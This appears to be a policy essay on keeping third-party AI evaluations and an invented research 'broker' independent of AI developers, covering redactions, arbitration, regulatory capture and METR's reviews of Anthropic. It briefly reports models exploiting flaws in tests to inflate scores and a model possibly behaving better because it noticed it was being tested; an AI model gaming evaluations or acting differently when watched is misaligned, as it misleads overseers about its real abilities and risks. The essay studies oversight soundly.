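A small deletion from a report can matter more than a large one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports describe the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks for misleading results. It allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. In one example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After METR discounted successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In another, the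 UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10m to 100m tokens, and the model's performance improved by up to 59%.

If a developer removed the sentence on exploited flaws or the size of the budget, the remaining score would be accurate but misleading. Readers of a redacted report should therefore be cautious about any result that lacks one of the six items.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR but wrote in her own name. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders can easily verify. An accountant's signature is useful without the working papers because other accountants know which rules the audit followed. AI evaluators have no such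 rules yet, so even an expert who trusts METR needs the evidence to learn how to improve the next assessment.

### What a good redaction table contains

METR's November report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so any such table will have some vague entries. The table below shows what the example broker could require, using an invented study of how a developer handles safety alerts.

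| Evidence removed | Conclusion it supports | Ground for removal | Can readers still check the conclusion? | Researcher's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores of an unreleased model | The new model hides its errors more often than the old one | Unreleased product | No | Justified until release |
| Two remarks by staff | Nobody read alerts at weekends | Confidential conversation | Partly, from the alert records | Not justified |
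| A customer's name | None | Customer data | Yes | Justified |

The column on conclusions is the most important because it lets readers see which conclusions to trust less. A count of removed words would be much less useful, since the customer's name might appear fifty times in the report while the two remarks take up three lines.

The researcher should write the table, and the developer should be able to object only to entries that would reveal the secret itself. Otherwise the developer could redact the evidence and then redact the researcher's complaint about it. The table should also state when each removal was made and when it expires.

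### Deadlines and a neutral arbiter

A deadline stops a developer from delaying a report until people lose interest in it. The example broker could give developers 30 days to request redactions, after which the researcher may publish. For comparison, the summary of the OpenAI pilot appeared 72 days after the work ended, though much of that time may have gone to writing the report and fixing the faults.

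Some delay is legitimate when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols, a term that usually means time to fix a weakness before the public learns of it. The broker could allow a delay of up to 90 days for details of the weakness, but let the researcher publish the rest of the report on time.

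Publication deadlines don't limit how much a developer can cut from a report. METR published its November report a week after its work at Anthropic ended, but without most of its best evidence. A short deadline might encourage a developer to remove anything doubtful, because its lawyers would have no time to look more closely.

A neutral arbiter could deal with excessive redactions by reading the full text and deciding whether the contract permits each one. Transluce can take disputes over redactions no further than a committee within OpenAI's own structure. The broker and the developers could instead agree on a list of outside experts before any dispute begins. For each dispute, the broker could then pick an expert at random and pay the fee itself, much as auditors were assigned and paid in the Gujarat experiment.

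If a quarter of the example broker's 96 projects led to a dispute, and each dispute took an arbiter two days at $2,000 a day, arbitration would cost $96,000 a year, or 1.6% of the broker's cash. Security checks on the arbiters might be harder to arrange than the money, since every arbiter would see secrets from several developers.

Arbiters will probably lean towards secrecy, because a wrongly redacted passage can be published later but a published secret cannot be made private again. To reduce the harm from this caution, each redaction could expire after 12 months unless the developer persuades an arbiter to renew it. Methods that give a developer an advantage now may be common knowledge by then.

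### A confidential copy for a public authority

A developer can refuse to publish its secrets and still show them to a public body. For example, on 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November report or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

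Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December. She gave one explanation for all the redactions, which was that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case against publication, but argued that it did not prevent Anthropic from sharing the report privately with a committee responsible for scrutiny.

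Byrne's argument is stronger. A confidential copy would help Anthropic's rivals only if somebody leaked it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak, since a parliamentary committee has little experience of protecting AI companies' technical secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute would be a more suitable reader because it already works with Anthropic on the security of its models. It could read the copy and tell the committee whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions.

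But the institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Byrne's committee has called for an AI safety law and a separate regulator, and it lists the lack of any statutory power to access models among the gaps in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Until Parliament passes such a law, a developer can often decline to share a report and face only bad publicity.

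A broker can create the duty by contract. The example broker's agreements could require that a named public authority receive the full version of each report on the day the redacted version is published. The authority would only need to be able to read the redacted parts and say publicly if they contradicted the published conclusions, without ruling on each redaction. Even if it rarely read the full reports, developers might be more careful about what they removed.

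OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce share its complete findings with someone other than OpenAI's managers, though so far only with the OpenAI foundation's committee. Developers may resist sending copies to a government, particularly a foreign one. The broker could offer them a choice of two or three authorities, but it should settle who will receive copies before the research begins, when neither side knows what the findings will be.

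## Look for signs that the broker has adopted the developers' view

A publication clause can't protect a finding that the broker's staff never wrote down because they had come to think it unimportant. Cognitive capture of this kind leaves no payment, vote or clause to inspect, so an auditor has to look for patterns in the broker's ordinary papers. Most of those patterns also have an innocent explanation.

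### Buiter's charge against the Federal Reserve

The economist Willem Buiter accused the Federal Reserve of cognitive capture at the annual Jackson Hole conference for central bankers in August 2008. He defined it as officials "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they oversee (quoted in Kwak 2014, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*).

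Buiter based his case on decisions where he thought the Fed had a better option at the time. In January 2008 it cut interest rates by three-quarters of a point at an unscheduled meeting, after share prices fell in Europe. That year it also began lending to securities dealers against assets valued by the dealers' own clearing banks, which had a reason to value them generously. Buiter thought the Fed had believed Wall Street's exaggerated claims about how much its losses would hurt the wider economy.

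Tax Justice Network's *Fireworks at Jackson Hole* (2008) quotes a Wall Street Journal blog's report that few participants seemed to support Buiter. The doubters had a point, because falling share prices can be an early warning of a weaker economy, so a central bank that cares nothing for bankers might cut rates too. Buiter acknowledged this difficulty.

### Kwak's three channels

James Kwak, a law professor, calls the same process cultural capture and describes three channels through which it works.

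People trust those they see as members of their own group. When experimenters sorted people into groups on a trivial basis, participants gave more money to fellow members and punished them less. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new consumer finance regulator. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, who replied, "No, I'm one of you." The person worked for the institution's existing regulator. Regulators of the largest institutions usually station staff on site, which Kwak thinks explains the remark. Embedded evaluators work in much the same way, so anyone judging an embedded team should ask how much time its members still spend with their own organisation.

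People defer to those with high status, even on subjects unrelated to that status. In one experiment, some participants received a star, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random. Other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game. Bank regulators saw bankers earn far more than they did, and famous economists endorsed the bankers' mathematical models. A broker's staff may similarly defer to a developer's chief scientist.

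Relationships make it harder to disappoint people whose opinion matters to us. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers, whose speed depended on how fast the colleagues directly behind them worked, because those colleagues could watch them. The effect disappeared when the cashiers' shifts rarely overlapped. A caseworker who speaks to the same engineer at a developer every week may find it harder to write a refusal than one who never speaks to the engineer.

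These channels need not favour industry. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment. A broker's staff might likewise join because they worry about AI, but this may not distance them much from developers, since some developers recruit people with the same worry.

The experiments show that small cues change how people behave in games and at shop tills, but not how much the same cues changed bank regulation. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because the regulators may simply have found the argument for free markets convincing. Kwak (2016) conceded this again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that regulators' decisions always have several sufficient causes. He still thinks it would be a mistake to guard only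 against bribery and similar inducements, because an industry that can't buy influence has more reason to cultivate it socially.

### When the developer supplies the facts

Even staff with an independent outlook can reach the developer's conclusion if all their facts come from the developer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this problem in technology policy, where lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask the dominant companies for it, although those companies are "not disinterested".

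A broker has trouble judging a developer's claim that an experiment is too dangerous. Suppose a researcher wants to record a model's activations, and the developer replies that the recordings would let a thief reconstruct the model. The broker's caseworker has never seen the model's design, so they can't tell whether this is true.

The broker could measure how much it depends on developers by recording the source of every technical claim that led to a refusal. Suppose 40 of the example broker's 104 refusals rested on such a claim, and the developer concerned was the only source in 36 of those cases. The claims might all be true, but the broker couldn't have known if any were false. It could pay outside engineers to check a sample of them, sometimes by running the same experiment on an open-weight model.

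It also helps if the broker writes its own questions for the developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. METR later asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring systems, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR still had to trust the answers, and it could not publish the answers to the checklist. But a developer has less control over what a reviewer learns when it answers the reviewer's questions than when it decides what to volunteer.

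### What AI policy experts reported

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024. They asked experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups how AI companies influence US policy, and did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews that named it |
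|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and measures people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to admired experts and executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists | 7 |
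| Donations and gifts | Money and favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Burying officials in submissions | 1 |

The counts reflect what these experts noticed, not how well each channel works. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewers showed the experts a list of channels before asking which ones mattered.

The top of the table is still useful for monitoring a broker. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A broker that judges developers only by measures the developers invented is in a similar position to the person arguing with the military.

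Some findings count against a simple comparison with banking. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak says bank regulators identified with banks. Most did not think US AI policy was captured, and Wei and colleagues warned against calling it captured while the rules were still under debate. One interviewee did think AI auditors were exposed to indirect influence, because they attend and speak at the same events as people from industry. But the interviews took place more than two years before developers agreed to the embedded evaluations of autumn 2026, which bring evaluators and developers much closer together.

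Later research has not settled what causes what. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps companies' interference in AI regulation, but the team said it could not draw a causal relationship from the attempts at capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

### Five signs in a broker's papers

| Sign | Record that would show it | Innocent explanation |
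|---|---|---|
| Staff adopt a developer's terms without argument | Successive handbooks, set beside the developer's documents and the minutes | The developer's term is the clearest one |
| Authors soften drafts before anyone asks | Every saved version, with the date the developer first saw one | The evidence didn't support the stronger wording |
| Topics disappear | Old work plans and the reasons for each change | Too few staff, or someone else answered the question |
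| Staff treat critics as unserious | Replies to complaints, reviewers' comments, invitation lists | The criticism was poor |
| Staff are surprised by facts outsiders knew | Dates of public reports, and of their first mention in the minutes | Staff knew but had promised confidentiality |

A change of wording matters if decisions change with it. Suppose the example broker's first handbook calls attempts to get past a model's safeguards "safeguard research", and the third calls them "policy violations", as the largest developer does. If the broker still accepts the same share of these projects, the new term has probably done no harm. If that share falls after the change, and the minutes record no discussion of it, staff may have begun to adopt the developer's view of the projects.

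Dropped topics and missed news are easier to check from outside. An auditor could choose ten important public reports about developers from the past year and look up when the broker's minutes first mention each one. If researchers complained on public forums for two months that a developer was slowing down their accounts, and the broker learned of it from a newspaper, its staff were probably talking to the developer much more than to the researchers. Their calendars would also show this. Kwak quotes the chair of a US financial regulator, who estimated in 2011 that over 90% of 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

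High standing doesn't always protect a critic. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, told the Fed's main policy conference that deregulation was making the financial system less stable. A senior Fed official and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and the Fed's policy did not change. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that AI executives often dismiss experts from outside the industry as "old" and out of date. An auditor can check whether a broker's replies to its ten harshest criticisms answer the arguments or only describe the people who made them.

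A single sign proves little, but several that all favour the same developer are more worrying. They are especially worrying if the auditor also looks for changes in the other direction, such as new topics the developer would dislike, and finds none.

### What METR's reviews of Anthropic show

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe. Three of them, from before the autumn 2026 reviews, show that a record can look reassuring or worrying depending on which part one reads.

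| Review | Subject | Main criticism | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Three significant issues and nine minor ones | Low, as Anthropic said |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Several weak supporting claims; the model may have behaved better because it noticed the tests | Very low but not negligible, as Anthropic said |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | The report did not adequately support its conclusion | Very low, as Anthropic said |

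The May review is the strongest evidence against capture. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and question framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field.

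A captured reviewer would be more likely to accept the argument along with the conclusion. METR also published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, and recommended that readers use the original.

METR endorsed Anthropic's bottom line all three times, and a company can quote the bottom line and leave out the rest. That would be a bigger concern if the risk had been high. Outsiders could check one reason METR gave for agreeing in March, which was that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic over whether the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

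### Alarming findings can help a developer

A frightening report does not prove that the evaluators who wrote it are independent. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that findings about dangerous abilities "play well for developers" because a model that can scheme or break into computers also sounds powerful. Developers can amplify such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards. Leicht thinks this puts evaluators under suspicion of collaborating with the companies, though he argues from incentives and offers no measurements.

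He also observes that evaluators rarely say whether a company should release a model they have tested. A warning with no recommendation has little consequence for the developer, and each time a model is released after a warning and no visible harm follows, the next warning becomes easier to ignore.

A better test is whether a finding would hurt the developer. A report that a model could help an attacker may bring the developer customers as well as bad publicity. A report that the company miscounted a survey in its own safety argument does not make the model look impressive. By this measure, METR's small point about the missing answer is better evidence of independence than a dramatic test result would be.

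### What ten favourable reports tell a reader

Suppose the example broker regularly reports on whether developers have kept their promises to researchers. A report is favourable if the developer would be glad to see it published. Assume that 70% of a neutral broker's reports are favourable, because developers mostly keep their promises, and that 95% of a captured broker's are. Nobody has measured either rate.

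If a captured broker reports favourably 95% of the time and a neutral one 70% of the time, the captured broker is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36, times as likely to give a favourable report. One such report would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of capture from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to about 25% (odds of 1.36 to 4). Ten in a row would multiply the original odds by about 21.

| Reports so far | Odds of capture multiplied by | Chance of capture, starting from 20% |
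|---|---|---|
| 1 favourable | 1.4 | 25% |
| 5 favourable | 4.6 | 54% |
| 10 favourable | 21 | 84% |
| 9 favourable, 1 unfavourable | 2.6 | 39% |
| 8 favourable, 2 unfavourable | 0.3 | 7% |

One favourable report is only weak evidence that a broker is captured. A single unfavourable report among the ten is much stronger evidence that it is neutral, because on these assumptions a neutral broker is six times as likely as a captured one to write it. A captured broker could therefore easily appear neutral by criticising something minor once a year, such as a developer's slow email replies, so readers should count only criticism that would harm the developer's interests.

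The result depends heavily on the assumption that a neutral broker would issue favourable reports 70% of the time. If developers behaved well enough to make that figure 90%, ten favourable reports in a row would raise the estimated chance of capture only from 20% to 30%. An auditor therefore needs an independent estimate of how developers behave, for instance from a survey of the researchers.

The calculation also assumes the reports are independent. If the ten reports concern only two developers, and the broker repeats its first verdict on each developer, they provide about as much evidence as two reports. The chance of capture would then be 32%.

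### Four tests and what each can miss

Kwak suggests several remedies, including outside review, advisory boards, staff from more varied backgrounds and appointed devil's advocates. He says these might help, but he expects cultural capture to be harder to prevent than bribery. Many of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought measures aimed specifically at cultural capture were largely hopeless. A broker should therefore choose tests that are also useful for other reasons.

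A second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision can expose one caseworker's leanings, but will miss any assumption both reviewers share. The broker could test for deference to status more directly by writing 20 short invented cases in which someone objects to a research project on technical grounds, and giving them to all ten caseworkers. Each caseworker would see half the objections under the name of a developer's senior scientist and half under that of an unknown engineer, assigned at random. If the caseworkers upheld 60% of the scientist's objections and 40% of the engineer's, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. Because the wording would be the same under both names, the name would probably explain the gap. Staff should agree to such exercises in advance, though they may behave better when they suspect one.

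An outside panel helps if its members move in different social circles from the broker's staff. AI researchers who attend the same conferences as developers may repeat the staff's view, and academic capture was the third most common worry in Wei and colleagues' interviews. The example broker could appoint a consumer lawyer, a trade unionist and a safety inspector from another industry, with one technical adviser to explain the cases. The panel would need the files as well as a summary, because staff who share a developer's view will leave out what they think is unimportant. Rajan's experience shows that an organisation can hear good criticism and still ignore it, so the broker should have to answer the panel in writing.

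Comparing drafts with final texts is the best test for softening, but simply counting the criticisms in each can mislead. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explains that Anthropic had fixed some of the problems and that some issues in the final version were new. An auditor should follow each criticism separately and record whether the developer fixed the problem, new evidence resolved the criticism, or it disappeared without explanation.

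The auditor should also check whether editors treat praise and criticism alike. Suppose the broker's first drafts contain 80 critical statements and 40 favourable ones, and editors weaken 24 of the critical statements (30%) and 4 of the favourable ones (10%). The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34 points. It needs explaining, because careful editing should remove unsupported praise too. To make this check possible, the broker must keep every draft, including those written before a developer saw anything.

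**Rotation of staff.** Moving caseworkers between developers weakens personal ties, as the cashier study would suggest, and a newcomer may question a habit that the last caseworker had stopped noticing. But newcomers also know less, so they may rely more on the developer's explanations. If the example broker's ten caseworkers changed developer every two years and took three months to learn each new one, the broker would lose an eighth of their time, worth $250,000 a year. Overlapping the old and new caseworkers for a few weeks would preserve some knowledge, and the departing caseworker could leave a list of the developer's unchecked claims. Rotation doesn't reduce the influence of a developer's status, since a caseworker who admires one famous laboratory will probably admire the next.

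## Judge one broker as a whole and choose the repairs

A broker can do well on one channel and badly on another, so an auditor needs to see the results side by side. The table collects the example broker's figures, all of which are invented, including those used earlier to illustrate individual tests.

| Channel | Figure found | What it shows | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The largest developer's exit would remove $4m and the models that 133 of 200 applicants want | One company could do great damage by leaving | Whether it has ever hinted that it might |
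| Money and credits | Developers supply 33% of the cash but 67% of all resources | Most of their leverage lies in credits | What the credits are really worth |
| Board | Developers nominate 4 of 9 members | Together they can block any two-thirds decision | Whether they vote together |
| Staff | 9 of 30 came from developers; 4 of the last 6 leavers joined one | Nothing unusual beside credit analysts or SEC lawyers | How the leavers handled their last files |
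| Questions | The broker accepts 60% of proposals on model behaviour and 20% on developers' conduct | Quality explains only 12 of the 40 points | Whether developers refused the documents |
| Query logs | 96 projects share one account | Developers can see each study's design | Whether anyone looks |
| Publication | None until someone reads the contracts | Nothing yet | Whether developers can remove evidence in secret |
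| Habits of thought | 36 of 40 technical refusals rested on the developer's word; editors weakened 30% of criticism and 10% of praise | Staff rarely check developers' claims and edit in their favour | Whether the claims were true and the criticism sound |

### The verdict

The evidence of capture comes from the broker's decisions. The broker approved 12 studies of developers' conduct when equal treatment would have produced about 29, and its editors weakened criticism three times as often as praise. The figures on access, money and the board show only what developers could do to the broker, and would be the same if every decision were fair.

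That is enough to conclude that the broker's decisions favour developers and that it needs repair now. Until the gap closes, it should also stop calling itself neutral on studies of developers' conduct. But the table doesn't show that the largest developer caused the bias, and nobody has found the letters, notes or threats that Carpenter and Moss would ask for as evidence.

The auditor also shouldn't count the rejected proposals and the softened drafts as two separate pieces of evidence, because one cautious head of research who approves projects and edits reports could be responsible for both.

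The files on the 17 missing conduct studies could change the verdict. If developers refused to hand over documents for most of them, the broker was weak rather than biased, and it should fix its contracts before changing its staff. The files would have to show that the broker requested the documents, because caseworkers who expect a refusal may not ask. A message in which the largest developer mentioned its credits shortly before a rejection would suggest bias and justify an accusation against that company. A contract that let developers secretly remove evidence would cast doubt on the broker's published reports, including the favourable ones.

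### Published schemes for rating independence

Readers may want a single score. Several published schemes rate evaluators or audits, though nobody designed them for brokers.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, rate power, access, adequacy and independence in words because numbers would suggest more precision than their evidence allows. They split power into authority over an evaluation's design and over its infrastructure, meaning computing power, data, funding and model access. In twelve African evaluation projects, control of the design alone never produced more than partial independence. Only two projects reached a high rating, and both also controlled their infrastructure. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure control and independence.

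Under this scheme, the example broker would probably rate as partly independent, because it writes its own criteria but developers supply the models. Adan and colleagues count credits as giving an evaluator only partial control, but they count a foundation grant as the evaluator's own money for as long as it lasts. That works for a single project, but a broker has to renew its grants, so its auditor should also ask what happens when they end.

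*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls and pays the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system it audits, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the overall grade, because a dishonest party needs only one weak point.

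The top grade for control requires a third party to appoint and pay the auditor, with enforceable rights of access, so no voluntary broker could reach it. Applied loosely to the example broker, the scheme would give 2 for control, because developers pay much of the cost, and 1 for evidence, because the evidence rests on developers' own logs. The lowest grade sets the overall grade, which could therefore be no higher than 1 even if the broker reformed its board, staffing and eligibility criteria. This rule usefully warns against relying on one strong safeguard, but it is a poor guide to which repair to make next. Ghanem and Al-Bander also concede that it makes sense only if a 2 on one scale means roughly the same as a 2 on another.

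Other schemes cover less of the problem. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation, such as enough access and control over the analysis. *Audit Cards* (2025) is a checklist for disclosing, among other things, whether the organisation has paid the auditors before and whether independent third parties helped to choose them.

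These schemes examine the arrangements for an evaluation or an audit, but none of them covers which proposals an intermediary turned down. The example broker could disclose every payment and conflict of interest and still reject four out of five conduct studies. Judging a broker therefore means examining its decisions over several years as well as its contracts. However, a verdict in words is harder to compare between brokers and easier to fudge. Publishing the same table every year would at least show which figures had changed.

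### How one repair can weaken another

A trust would stop developers from withdrawing their $2m in cash, but the largest developer could still withdraw $4m in credits. The total that developers could withdraw each year would fall from $8m to $6m, so the largest developer's share of it would rise from half to two-thirds. The broker would be safer overall, but its director would have as much reason as before to fear losing that $4m.

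Accepting more credits would make this worse. If developers doubled their credits in response to criticism, their share of the broker's resources would rise from 67% to 78%. Adan and colleagues call this kind of problem a "control gap", which more resources on the same terms would not close.

Developers that lose their board seats may seek influence through access contracts instead. No developer governs METR, yet developers have sought control over what evaluators publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports experts' warning that, without agreed standards or legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. A developer that loses its vote on a broker's priorities can ask the broker to exclude certain subjects when their contract is up for renewal. Outsiders would find this harder to notice than a vote recorded in the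 minutes, so the broker should publish its access terms before it changes its board.

Strict staffing rules can leave a broker more dependent on developers for facts. If the example broker dismissed everyone who had worked for a developer, it might lose the people best able to check the 36 claims it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger for auditors, because many of the experts hold shares in AI companies. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, those who recently left a developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. The lead auditor might then be a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, but requiring the lead to sign the findings would discourage this.

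A cap on each developer's share of funding can also be too strict. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. The example broker's largest developer provides 33% of its resources. If the broker worked with three developers and capped each at 15%, the foundations' $4m would have to make up at least 55% of its resources, so it could accept only about $3.3m from developers instead of $8m. Brundage and colleagues suspect that frontier AI may need a higher threshold because it has so few companies.

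### What each safeguard costs developers

| Safeguard | What the developer gives up | A cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months' notice | The freedom to leave quickly | Six months |
| No votes on the board | Influence over priorities | Votes on security standards only |
| Disclosure of every redaction | The chance to avoid questions about missing evidence | Disclosure by broad category |
| Query logs held by the broker | Direct sight of possible attacks | Logs held by the broker, with immediate alerts |
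| Reserved places for conduct studies | Documents, staff time and perhaps reputation | A smaller share in the first year |

Restrictions on hiring former employees burden the developer little because the broker bears most of the expense, so a broker gains nothing in negotiations by dropping them.

METR's pilot with four developers is the best real example of trading strictness for participation. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and the silent exit and the high bar for contesting redactions were among the concessions. Nobody knows whether any of the four would have refused stricter terms. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If it tightens the terms, the number of companies that return will be better evidence about this trade-off than argument.

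A better agreement can follow a weak first one, as METR's embedded team found at Anthropic, but older terms still governed METR's heavily redacted November report.

### One developer or three

Suppose the example broker works with three developers. The largest gives $4m in credits, and the other two each give $1m in credits and $1m in cash. The broker can propose a full or a partial set of safeguards.

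Under the full set of repairs, developers have no votes, can remove only a short list of secrets, and must let 30% of projects study their own conduct. Only one of the smaller developers agrees. Under the partial set, developers keep their seats but don't vote on studies of their own conduct, and they can remove any confidential information as long as the researcher may say that something was removed. All three developers agree, and conduct studies keep their present number of places. These reactions and the redaction figures below are invented.

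| | Full set | Partial set |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly resources | $6m | $12m |
| Projects | 16 | 96 |
| Projects on the largest developer's models | 0 | 64 |
| Projects on developers' conduct | 5 | 12 |
| Projects that lose key evidence | 0 | 24, of which 6 on conduct |
| Projects readers can fully check | 16 | 72 |
| Conduct projects readers can fully check | 5 | 6 |

The partial set is far better for research on model behaviour, and it lets researchers compare developers. The two sets are almost equal for research on developers' conduct, but the full set would be better if developers removed key evidence from eight of the 12 conduct projects instead of six. Even then, the full set would cover only the company willing to accept the strictest terms, which may be the one with the least to hide.

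The broker could also add the 30% share to the partial set and risk losing the largest developer. If that developer stayed, readers could check about 14 of 29 conduct projects. If it left, they could check five of about 10. On conduct research alone, the broker would gain eight checkable studies if the developer stayed and lose one if it left. But its departure would also cut the number of checkable projects across all subjects from 72 to about 22. A broker founded to study companies' behaviour should probably take that risk, but one founded mainly to help researchers look inside models probably shouldn't.

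A legal duty to give access would change the choice of repairs, because developers could no longer refuse the full set by leaving. The broker could then run 96 projects, 29 of them on conduct, without letting developers remove key evidence. This assumes that the law covers publication and that researchers still get free queries. If developers obeyed the law but stopped giving credits, the broker could afford only 32 projects, assuming it could spare $2m for queries at list price. About 10 would be on conduct, which is still more than readers could check under either voluntary arrangement, but there would be much less research in total than under the partial set.

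### A new broker writing its charter

Before a broker admits its first researcher, nobody loses access if negotiations fail. The broker should use this period to secure the terms that would be hardest to add later.

The broker should first secure the right to disclose redactions. Cotra's argument that the field can't build safety standards on opaque judgment is strongest at this stage, since the first contracts may become the model for later ones. Next, the broker should settle the charter's rules on sanctions, vacancies and amendments, because a minority of nominees could later block any change to them. It should then negotiate notice periods and supply terms.

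Security is the best area for a broker to make concessions to developers. Hurel and colleagues, whose project drew on 39 experts, describe developers restricting access over security fears while evaluators lack the information they need. They assign responsibility for each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. A broker could meet its share by giving researchers only the access their work needs and ending that access on a fixed date. It could also begin with public models, or let developers observe work on sensitive systems. Each concession should expire after a year unless the broker renews it, because the developer will otherwise treat it as the normal arrangement.

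The founders should refuse to open if developers insist on removing evidence secretly or on choosing the director. If only one developer signs, the founders should not call the body neutral, because it would then be that company's research programme and should carry the company's name.

### An existing broker with one dominant developer

The example broker is in this position, and the order of its repairs matters because the largest developer can react to each one.

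1. Publish refusals, departures, recusals and the full value of credits, and have a second panel rescore applications. None of this needs a developer's consent, unless a contract forbids the disclosure.
2. Renew the largest developer's contract with a notice period and a right to disclose redactions.
3. Exclude the four nominees from votes on developers' conduct.
4. Put the developers' cash into a trust, and raise money to buy queries.
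5. Apply stricter rules on shares and cooling-off periods to new staff, then extend them to current staff who decide applications.

If the broker changed its board before it changed the contract, the largest developer could leave at once. The board change may also need one nominee's vote. A smaller developer's nominee might agree, since the rule would also bind the largest developer.

In return, the broker could let nominees keep their votes on security standards and reserve a smaller share of places for conduct studies at first. A 15% share would give those studies 14 places, two more than now. The broker shouldn't give up the second panel, because without it nobody could tell whether the other repairs had worked.

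If the largest developer refuses both a notice period and disclosure, the broker should drop that developer before considering closure. The broker would still have $8m and about 32 projects. Closing makes sense if the gap on conduct studies persists for a second year, the nominees block every change to the charter, and developers cite the broker as proof of their openness. The nominees can't stop the five outside members from resigning together and publishing their reasons. Researchers can decide sooner, and should refuse a grant whose terms let a developer hide that it removed evidence.

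### A broker whose access rests on law

A broker with legal backing should first make sure the rules set the price of queries, the level of access and the deadlines. Otherwise, a developer could comply by offering a few expensive queries to an old model. Next, the broker needs the rapid, independent mediation of access disputes that Brundage and colleagues recommend. They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as accounting standards allow, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A voluntary broker that did this might lose the developer, but one with legal backing could state in its report that it treated the missing answer as unfavourable.

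The broker can then adopt the full set of board and publication rules. It can afford to cover some of developers' costs, such as staff time spent on unusually large requests. It may also need flexible hiring rules, because a law won't increase the number of experts available.

Legal backing shifts some of the developers' leverage to the government. A ministry that funds the broker and appoints its board could steer it away from awkward subjects, or narrow its mandate as the US government did with its own AI testing centre in 2025. Several bodies should therefore appoint the board jointly, and the budget should run for several years.

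The broker should decline the role if the law lets each developer choose among competing brokers. Competing brokers would have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had when the plants they audited chose and paid them. A regulator could avoid this by assigning developers to brokers itself.
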